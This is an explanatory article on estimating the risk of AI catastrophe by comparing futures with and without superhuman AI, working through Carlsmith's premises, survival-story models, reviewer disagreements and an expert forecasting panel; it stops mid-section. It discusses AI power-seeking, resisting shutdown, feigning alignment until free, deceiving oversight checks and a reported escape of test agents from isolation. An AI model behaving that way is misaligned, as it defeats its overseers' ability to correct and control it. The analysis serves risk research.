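# Reasoning about catastrophic AI risk by comparing futures with and without superhuman AI

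## How splitting the question into two futures works

Comparing futures with and without superhuman AI is a method for estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and for finding out why people's estimates differ so much. The user picks a date and asks how likely superhuman AI is by then. They then judge the danger separately for the *arrival future*, in which somebody builds superhuman AI by that date, and the *non-arrival future*, in which nobody does.

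### Terms

*Superhuman AI* means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Existing systems outdo experts at only some of that work, so they don't meet this definition. Writers set the threshold differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) study "transformative AI", which would do every economically valuable task better than people and so could replace human labour altogether.

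A *tail risk* is an outcome that looks unlikely but would be so bad that it still matters to decisions. For example, few households expect a house fire, but most insure against one.

A forecast of catastrophe means little without a threshold for what counts as one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and forecasters, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. The survey also has a separate question about "major harm" from AI, for which 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is enough. Someone could consistently think that major harm is almost certain and a global catastrophe nearly impossible.

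An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It need not involve mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live in comfort but with no real say over where civilisation goes and no way to regain one. The paper adds a third endpoint, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Conversely, a disaster that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

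One reason to fear losing control of superhuman AI is ordinary competition. Firms and governments that hand decisions to faster, cheaper AI will tend to beat rivals that wait for human approval, so, as Growiec and Prettner argue, authority could pass to AI systems without anybody having chosen a general handover. They also argue that almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and holds more resources, so a system whose goals differ from what people want may have reason to resist shutdown and gather power. Greater intelligence would not by itself correct its goals, and once the system could block changes to its own programming, its makers would get no second try. This could happen without a conscious or hostile machine, but several things would have to go wrong together, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that a capable AI need not seek power at all. The computer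 scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, holds that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody builds one in.

People in the field call their personal probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe their *p(doom)*. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in May 2009, in a comment on the web forum LessWrong, where he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He was referring to prophecies of the end of the world in general. Newspapers began using the term in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known researchers began to warn about AI.

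By 2024, people were using "p(doom)" to mean several different things. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that one speaker means the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, another the chance that it does so within two centuries, and a third the chance that everyone dies *if* somebody builds human-level AI. A reader replying to King imagined a conversation between two people who both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction is unlikely. One counts disempowerment as doom and answers 90%, while the other counts only extinction and answers 5%, so they mistakenly think they disagree.

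### The formula

Splitting the question into two futures removes some of this confusion, because it cannot start until somebody has named a date, a threshold and a condition. The probability of catastrophe is then the probability of arrival times the danger if arrival happens, plus the probability of non-arrival times the danger if it does not:

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe given arrival) + P(non-arrival) × P(catastrophe given non-arrival)

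Each of the two "given" terms is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The formula is a rule of arithmetic that doesn't depend on any theory of AI. It holds whenever exactly one of the two futures must happen, so people can disagree only about which probabilities to put into it.

Suppose arrival by the chosen date has a probability of 50%, catastrophe has a probability of 10% if superhuman AI arrives, and of 1% if it does not. (These numbers are for illustration; actual expert forecasts are another matter.) Then

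0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055

or 5.5%. It may help to picture a thousand possible futures. Superhuman AI arrives in 500 of them, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. It fails to arrive in the other 500, and 5 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 55 in all, 50 of them in the arrival future.

The overall figure is an average of the dangers in the two futures, weighted by how likely each future is. Someone who accepts the 10% danger with superhuman AI and the 1% danger without it gets 1.9% if they think its arrival is 10% likely, and 9.1% if they think it is 90% likely. Arguments about timing can only move the figure between 1% and 10%, and moving it outside that range takes an argument about the dangers themselves.

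Growiec and Prettner use a longer version. Arrival is the first fork of their tree, with probability *p*₁. After it come the chance that AI takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), the chance that its goals are then wrong from the start (*p*₃), and the chance that, if the goals begin well, the system later drifts from human interests and resists correction (*p*₄). Their total is

p(doom) = *p*₁ × [*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄]

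and the bracket is the danger given arrival. Setting all four probabilities at one half gives about 19%. Making arrival certain, and putting the other three at 30%, 30% and 50%, gives about 20%. The totals are practically equal, yet dividing out *p*₁ leaves a danger given arrival of 37.5% in the one case and 19.5% in the other. The two economists, who chose the inputs as illustrations, warn that such cases "are not equivalent", since they lead to different prospects for growth and welfare.

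### Two sceptics with the same number

The same thing happens with small numbers, where it is easier to miss. Suppose two people both dismiss the risk from superhuman AI as about half a percent. Ruth sees only a 5% chance that such AI arrives by the chosen date, but a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Omar sees a 50% chance that it arrives, but only a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying each person's two probabilities gives both of them an arrival term of 0.5%.

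| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 5% | 50% |
| Catastrophe given arrival | 10% | 1% |
| Arrival term | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Arrival term if arrival becomes certain | 10% | 1% |
| Arrival term if the danger given arrival proves to be 20% | 1% | 10% |

The last two rows show how differently Ruth and Omar should react to news. Proof that superhuman AI was about to arrive would multiply Ruth's figure by twenty but only double Omar's. Proof that such systems were much harder to control than people had hoped would multiply Omar's figure by twenty and double Ruth's.

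A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main issue. Ruth's crux is timing, so she should follow measurements of what AI can do. One is the "time horizon" benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes panellists' forecasts of that benchmark and of what might enable or block human-level AI by 2040. Omar can ignore most of this because he already expects superhuman AI to arrive. His crux is control, so a new benchmark record ought to interest him less than an event like the one in 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of an isolated environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

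They may also want different policies, so they could both oppose one AI safety bill but disagree about the next. Ruth could reasonably favour an early-warning system that triggers strict limits if arrival starts to look close, and until then she may see little reason to restrict AI companies. Omar has less use for the warning. He might spend money on preparing workers and institutions for a technology he expects to see, and on maintaining whatever safety practices justify his 1%. He might also oppose a halt, because it would deprive him of benefits he thinks have an even chance of arriving.

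In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this split to study a real disagreement. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the American economy in each case. They then used the answers to work out why experts disagreed about the long-run economy. Most of the disagreement came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, which is Omar's kind of question, and less came from different views of how fast AI would improve. The study covered outcomes such as growth and employment, so the finding does not carry over to catastrophe, but it shows that a dispute that seems to be about timelines can be mostly about the effects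 of AI.

### Three traps

The non-arrival future means only that superhuman AI has not arrived by 2030, so it could still arrive later. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he could not rule out its coming within nine months. Ord's own definition of transformative AI is AI that is able to take over the world and is already doubling the speed of scientific progress. Someone with Ord's median should expect to be in the non-arrival future in 2030 and still expect such AI to arrive later.

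When the date for arrival is earlier than the date for catastrophe, it is a mistake to treat non-arrival as if superhuman AI will never come. For example, if the question is about catastrophe by 2100 and arrival means arrival by 2030, the non-arrival future includes cases where superhuman AI comes after 2030. If it has not arrived by 2030 but has a 60% chance of coming later in the century, with the same 10% danger, then the danger in the non-arrival future is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. The danger would be 1% only if there were no chance of a later arrival.

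**A future without superhuman AI has its own dangers and losses.** Pandemics and nuclear war could still happen, and ordinary AI can do damage too. In Growiec and Prettner's tree, there is no existential risk from AI if transformative AI does not arrive, because they study takeover by such systems and explicitly exclude accidents and deliberate misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, argue in effect that control can fail with much more limited AI if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to decisions that matter. Theirs is the safer assumption for catastrophes in general, and Growiec and Prettner's zero should not be used outside their model.

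Leaving out the second half of the formula also distorts the comparison between Ruth and Omar. If each of them assigns a 1% chance of catastrophe from any cause to the non-arrival future, Ruth's total is 0.5% + 0.95%, or 1.45%, and Omar's is 0.5% + 0.5%, or 1%. Nearly two thirds of Ruth's total comes from the future without superhuman AI. Omar considers the two futures equally dangerous, so the probability of arrival doesn't affect his total.

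The formula counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out these losses. Growiec and Prettner describe the future without superhuman AI as "more of the same", with a small to moderate rise in growth. If superhuman AI arrives and takes over with goals that suit humanity, they think output could grow by 20 to 30% a year, close to the historical pace of computing hardware. Other economists find that far too high, but even a fraction of it would pay for a great deal of medicine. Weighing such gains against the danger requires an *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the choice of values is itself disputed.

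**A difference between two conditional probabilities does not by itself show causation.** In the worked example, catastrophe is ten times as likely with superhuman AI as without it. Preventing superhuman AI might not remove nine tenths of the danger, though, because the futures in which it arrives early may differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences could be causing the harm.

Suppose the great powers are equally likely to be in an arms race or at peace. In an arms race, superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving and catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. In peacetime, the chances are 20% and 1%. Suppose also that AI adds nothing to the danger, which comes entirely from the rivalry. Four fifths of the futures with superhuman AI are then arms-race futures, so their risk of catastrophe is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. Only a fifth of the futures without it are arms-race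 futures, so their risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. Catastrophe is therefore nearly three times as likely in futures where superhuman AI arrives, even though AI is harmless in this example. A catastrophe can also prevent superhuman AI from arriving, as a war that wrecked the world's chip factories might, and this would add to the risk in the futures without it.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute write that asking for forecasts under different AI scenarios lets them "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. To go further, a forecaster would have to hold the rest of the world fixed and change only the AI, which is harder to imagine and even harder to check.

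Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept because what happens depends on what people decide to do. He had grown tired of hearing staff at AI companies quote the number as though their own decisions did not affect it. He is right about the habit, but a forecaster can account for his point by adding the choice to the formula's condition. Ruth's 10% might be an average of 4% if governments demand strict testing and 16% if they do not, with each equally likely. A minister deciding whether to demand the testing needs those two figures rather than the 10%, along with some reason to believe that the testing accounts for the gap.

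## Arguments that multiply conditional steps: survival stories and Carlsmith's estimate

The basic formula requires the probability of disaster if superhuman AI arrives, which few people can estimate directly. A common approach, which Growiec and Prettner's tree also follows, is to break the path to disaster into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. In one well-known attempt, a group of philosophers listed the ways humanity could survive and asked how likely all of them were to fail. In another, Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, started from the things that would have to happen for humanity to lose control.

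### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. This definition is looser than the one for superhuman AI, since the philosophers think that millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons might meet it. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI governs but people remain largely free in their private lives, which could still be an existential catastrophe in the sense of the previous section. The philosophers consider the next few thousand years.

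If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. In a *technical plateau*, the first premise fails because the science is too hard for anyone to build superhuman AI. The main evidence against this story is that models have so far improved predictably with more computing power. A great deal of money and talent is also going into the next ones, and once AI can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. Sceptics have replied that scaling up language models won't teach them to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these doubts bear on the next few decades, while their question covers millennia. That is fair, but their answer depends heavily on the long horizon. A barrier that held until 2100 would barely change their estimate, even though it would matter enormously to everyone now alive.

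In a *cultural plateau* the first premise fails because humanity bans the research, perhaps by controlling the scarce chips that large models need. A ban would require governments to agree that the danger is real, give up large profits, and trust each other to stop. Any country that stopped alone would lose the benefits while its rivals went on creating the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg fire ended airship travel and the Three Mile Island meltdown held back nuclear power in America. But a small accident may not persuade anyone, and an accident large enough to persuade every government is less likely. Even large harms don't always lead to bans, since air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars are still legal. None of the philosophers' examples has held a technology back for anything close to a thousand years.

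The second premise fails under *alignment*, where powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy anybody. An AI could meet this condition without being benevolent, for example by caring only about pure mathematics or by leaving for space and never coming back. But such an AI would earn its makers nothing, so they would build another that they could use. A useful AI will probably serve one company or country against others. It will also need electricity and hardware that people want for themselves, and it may resist their attempts to control it. Cappelen and colleagues have little faith in the best-known training method of the time, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they liked.

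*Oversight* also denies the second premise. In this story, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people detect and disable them every time. That is hard to sustain because supervisors miss things, shutdown switches fail, and small risks accumulate. If oversight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 14% chance of surviving two thousand years.

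But this accumulation depends on the yearly risk not falling too quickly. If it started at one in a thousand and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. AI itself might help to reduce the risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and danger won't improve in step, so there will be periods when the methods for controlling a new capability are inadequate, and over thousands of years a few bad periods could be enough. They also expect developers to use any safety margin to build something more powerful. Both points are plausible, but the pessimism about oversight requires the bad periods to keep coming for millennia, and neither point gives a reason to expect that.

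The choice of survival story affects what people should do now. Someone who expects a technical plateau can concentrate on ordinary harms such as misinformation. Someone relying on alignment has reason to fund alignment research and, Cappelen and colleagues suggest, to treat AI systems well enough that they have less cause for conflict. Someone relying on oversight needs better monitoring and shutdown tools. Relying on a ban is more awkward, because preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. Suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurred, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys everyone. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They think people who hope for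 a ban should prepare to make use of accidents and near misses, which few safety researchers do.

### From stories to a total

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to four biased coins. Humanity tosses them in order and is destroyed only if every one lands tails:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

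They then calculate the total for several imaginary people. The table gives each person's confidence that each story will save humanity if the earlier ones fail. Multiplying the first two probabilities of failure gives the chance that powerful AI emerges, and multiplying the last two gives the danger if it does, so the results fit the basic formula.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
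|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Powerful AI emerges | 1% | 25% | 72% | 66.5% | 81% |
| Destruction if it does | 1% | 25% | 30% | 72% | 81% |
| **Destruction overall** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

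The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, and these differences compound to make the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 6,561 times the optimist's. The alignment fan and the ban fan nearly agree about whether powerful AI will emerge, but one's estimate is more than twice the other's because they disagree about what would happen after that. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and 25% chance, which puts the chance of destruction between 32% and 81% (the paper misprints the lower figure as 24%).

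Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They suppose that plateaus have an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance that powerful AI emerges. Anyone who wants to keep the total risk below 5% must then be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. They regard this as a strong commitment, but it doesn't seem very strong. Plenty of engineers would be 95% sure that people can control a machine they have built, which would bring the total down to 1%. The engineers may be wrong, but showing that requires the arguments about goals and accumulating risk, which the multiplication does not strengthen.

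### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, chose a closer date, 2070, so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He considered systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They needn't be superhuman at nearly everything, so his threshold is lower than the one in the previous section.

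Like Growiec and Prettner, Carlsmith worried that almost any goal would give a capable planner a reason to gather power. He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
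| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but developers only need one that behaves well under the conditions it will actually meet. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expected testing to catch many problems before deployment. The step from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, to human disempowerment is also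 a large one.

Dividing Carlsmith's 5% estimate by his probability for the first premise gives a risk of about 8% if APS systems become feasible. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. He had always treated the 5% as uncertain. When he used low and high values for all six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

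### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report, and twelve of them gave their own estimates. These range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a nearly four-million-fold difference. Half of the estimates are 2% or lower, and the rest are 3.5% or higher.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, assigning a probability of 0.1% to the premise that alignment is much harder and 0.5% to disempowerment. Those two figures account for almost all of his optimism, since his other four multiply to about 4%. He doubted that so many goals would lead a machine to seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that they would, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges that he thinks such proofs face.

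Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, gave the highest estimate, above 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, assigned the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but he distrusted the multiplication and gave 65% as his overall estimate.

Two reviewers whose estimates fall in the middle, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, both put the risk at about 2%. Like Ruth and Omar, the sceptics from the previous section, they agree on the number but on little else.

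| | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 10% | 90% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment much harder | 30% | 80% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 75% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe | no figure | 70% |
| Danger if APS systems become feasible | 17% | 2.5% |

Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would build APS systems in time. The engineer expected them to be built and alignment to be hard, but thought people would learn from early failures and prevent the expensive ones. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's estimate should rise to around 17% (counting his missing last step as certain), while the engineer's would hardly change.

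### How long chains go wrong

Soares objected mainly to the method. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near one half. Six steps at one half multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%, so someone can lower the final probability just by splitting an argument into more steps. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures and suspected that the number of steps had produced it.

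The standard example of this mistake, the *multi-stage fallacy*, comes from politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who gets through the first two or three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the remaining stages should go up.

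A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a disaster needs six failures, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world each failure has an 80% chance of happening, and in a careful one each has a 20% chance. Nobody knows which world this is, so the chance of any one failure, taken alone, is 50%. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The right answer is

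½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.13

or 13%, eight times as much. The first failure is evidence of a careless world, so the second has a 68% chance of following it and the third a 76% chance. Someone who keeps writing down 50% has forgotten that the earlier steps were supposed to have happened.

Carlsmith knew of this danger before Soares wrote, and his report includes a version with only three steps: 65% that APS systems become feasible, 35% that alignment is much harder, and 20% that the result is an existential catastrophe. The total is again about 5%, whereas Soares's theory would predict a figure closer to 12.5%. But Carlsmith had spent a long time with the six-step version and had tried to make his numbers agree, which weakens this as evidence against the theory. Soares also did the exercise, and his figures multiply to 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the longer chain lowered his total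 even though he was watching for the effect.

He also applied the method to survival. Suppose humanity can survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Somebody who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would arrive at a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith rightly answers that the calculation works only if all three conditions are necessary. They probably aren't, since people might solve an easy problem in fifteen years or get by with a mediocre research culture. Multiplying many steps is correct when a claim does require many things to happen, as in Carlsmith's example of a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The number of steps should follow from what the claim requires, and any common cause behind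 them, such as general incompetence, should be a separate step.

Multiplying steps also lowers the estimate in *AI Survival Stories*. The paper is meant to make optimists explain how humanity would survive, but its calculation still requires four failures for humanity to be destroyed, so anyone who gives each failure a 50% chance gets 6.25%. The failures are probably linked, though. If alignment has failed because systems learned to hide their goals, oversight will be harder for the same reason.

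A chain can also leave out other routes to its conclusion. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and a system that lacked one of Carlsmith's three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, treats his 5% as a lower bound. Carlsmith also left out deliberate misuse by people. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave 30% for Carlsmith's kind of catastrophe and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. Omissions have the opposite effect in the philosophers' calculation, because any way of surviving that their four stories don't cover would make destruction less likely.

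In an online discussion of the draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, a reader remarked that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called that "an awful lot of confidence". The remark doesn't show that 5% is too low, since people are rightly more than 95% confident that many particular disasters won't happen. It is still a useful reminder that a low estimate needs to be defended, even if it seems cautious.

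### Grace's objections to the steps

Multiplying probabilities carefully doesn't help if the reasoning behind each step is bad. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the basic argument for existential risk from AI. Grace founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, so a general dislike of the subject doesn't explain her objections.

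Grace begins with goals, arguing that a useful machine need not be a maximiser. A maximiser always does whatever would most increase some quantity, which gives it a reason to take control of nearly everything. A useful machine could instead work for Walmart's profits as a good manager does, planning and forecasting without considering whether to reprogram the customers' brains. Buyers would also prefer such a machine, because a maximiser is dangerous to its owner too. Some of this objection leaves Carlsmith's argument intact, since his argument requires only that a system plan and understand the uses of power. Grace also imagined an economy in which most demand was for tools like the image generator DALL-E. That part has held up poorly, as companies now sell agents that pursue long tasks on their own. It is still unclear how far such agents are from being maximisers.

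Grace next objects to the claim that a small error in an AI's values would be fatal. Pessimists have argued this because a future missing one ingredient, such as a dislike of boredom, might be worthless. She compares their argument to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Such a face does look wrong, but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose. If AI learns values from examples as well as it learns faces, its errors may be no larger than the ordinary differences between people's values.

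The best reply is an exception she makes herself, that a system might understand what its trainers want and imitate it until it is free to do something else. Its real goals could then be almost anything. A developer can see that a picture includes a nose, but can't see the motive behind good behaviour in the same way. Much depends on how often training produces such systems, and Carlsmith wasn't sure either. He called deception "a fairly specific behavior" that needs particular incentives and has to go undetected, which is one reason he put the alignment premise at 40% rather than higher.

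Grace then questions whether a machine would win because it is cleverer. People dominate the planet largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius could struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society, particularly if it can't own property or vote and everyone is suspicious of it.

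This objection works well against the idea that a single slightly superhuman system would take over in a week, but less well against millions of such systems. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system could share what they learn and coordinate better than people do, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows. She accepts that AI might gain power gradually as it came to do more of the world's thinking. So the objection suggests that people would have more time to respond, which would help only if they used it.

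She also doubts that taking over the world would be worth the trouble. Owning the universe might help her find romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort, and the same is true of nearly every goal people have. An AI trying to raise Amazon's market share might never find murder to be its best plan. Still, a takeover would have fewer downsides for a machine that didn't need human civilisation to survive, and fewer still as the machine became more capable. Grace agrees that a takeover would probably be easier for AI than for her, but she writes that evidence is needed to determine how much easier, and she had none to settle it.

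Her last objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual can, and their goals don't quite match what people want. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to have destroyed humanity. But corporations consist of people, who have human limits, need food and air, and sometimes refuse orders or go to the press. Carlsmith makes a similar point. The comparison is still useful because it shows what protects people from corporations now. People would lose much of that protection from a company that replaced most of its staff with AI.

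A reader persuaded by Grace might halve Carlsmith's probability for the alignment premise and divide the one for disempowerment by four, which would lower the total from 5.1% to about 0.6%. Lowering it further, to a risk that everyone could ignore, would require confidence like Thorstad's.

### Physical limits and checkpoints

Another argument for optimism, which Carlsmith took seriously, is that an AI system seeking power would face many obstacles, and each would give people a chance to notice and step in. To expand, it would need computing power, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Developing new weapons or medicines takes laboratories, materials and experiments that can't be rushed. A project of that size is hard to hide from banks, companies and governments, especially if they are looking. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AI systems would cause a series of worsening failures,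 such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people would contain each one and respond with recalls, laws and perhaps bans.

He also saw how this could fail. If AI took over much of AI research, capabilities might grow too fast for anybody to learn from one failure before the next. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so cautious developers might fall behind reckless ones. And a system might behave well for years after its release, giving people no early incident to learn from, and try to take power only once the world was in enough disorder to make the attempt worth the risk.

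Soares is much more pessimistic, starting with the physical limits. He thinks the hard part of building something like a lethal molecular machine is designing it, and that an AI could do the rest by hiring people over the internet to do the lab work. Carlsmith replied that most takeover stories rely on exotic technology of this sort or on nearly unlimited hacking, and are harder to tell without them. That seems right, so the limits of hacking and biotechnology are worth studying whatever one thinks of the rest of the argument.

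Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether people would act on a warning. Soares called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and said that governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries would ban research and even threaten war against those that broke the bans. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because a system able to kill 50 million people would probably be able to kill everyone.

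The checkpoints argument can also contain the mistake that Soares accused Carlsmith of making. If a dangerous system had to pass ten independent checks, each with a 50% chance of catching it, fewer than one in a thousand such systems would get through. But the checks may all depend on the same thing, such as the system's inability to deceive the people running them. If one dangerous system in ten can deceive all of those people, at least a tenth get through however many checks there are. Ten inspections of a model's behaviour may therefore give less protection than three safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as a limit on the chips it can use, a bank that freezes unexplained payments, and a laboratory that won't make a molecule until a chemist has looked at it.

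## Expert forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress

Carlsmith and the philosophers estimated the risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of those steps. Another method is to describe a future to a large group of experts and ask them how likely a catastrophe is in it. The Forecasting Research Institute does this through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has sent the same people a new survey, called a "wave", about once a month since June 2025.

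### The panel and its three scenarios

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute sought experts whom a government would be likely to consult: heavily cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff who had worked on leading AI models, and researchers at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

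About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists completed a survey, and they were not quite typical of the group. Some 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as how worried a person already was. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, which suggests that the experts take the work seriously. The institute also pays for accuracy where it can, but payment can do little to improve answers to a question about 2100.

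For many questions, panelists must imagine one of three scenarios for the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if some system is about as reliable at it as a professional and the computing costs no more than that professional's 2025 salary for the same hours. The table condenses the wording that Murphy and colleagues published.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
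|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | A capable assistant | An effective collaborator | Competes with the best human minds and can surpass them |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to difficult problems | Rapid improvements to things like solar cells, but no revolutions | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
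| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with ordinary editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the same in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The rapid scenario is close to one in which superhuman AI arrives by 2030. It is stricter in one respect, because it requires AI that can repair a pipe, which superhuman AI need not be able to do. In both the slow and moderate scenarios, superhuman AI does not arrive by 2030.

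### Catastrophe in each future

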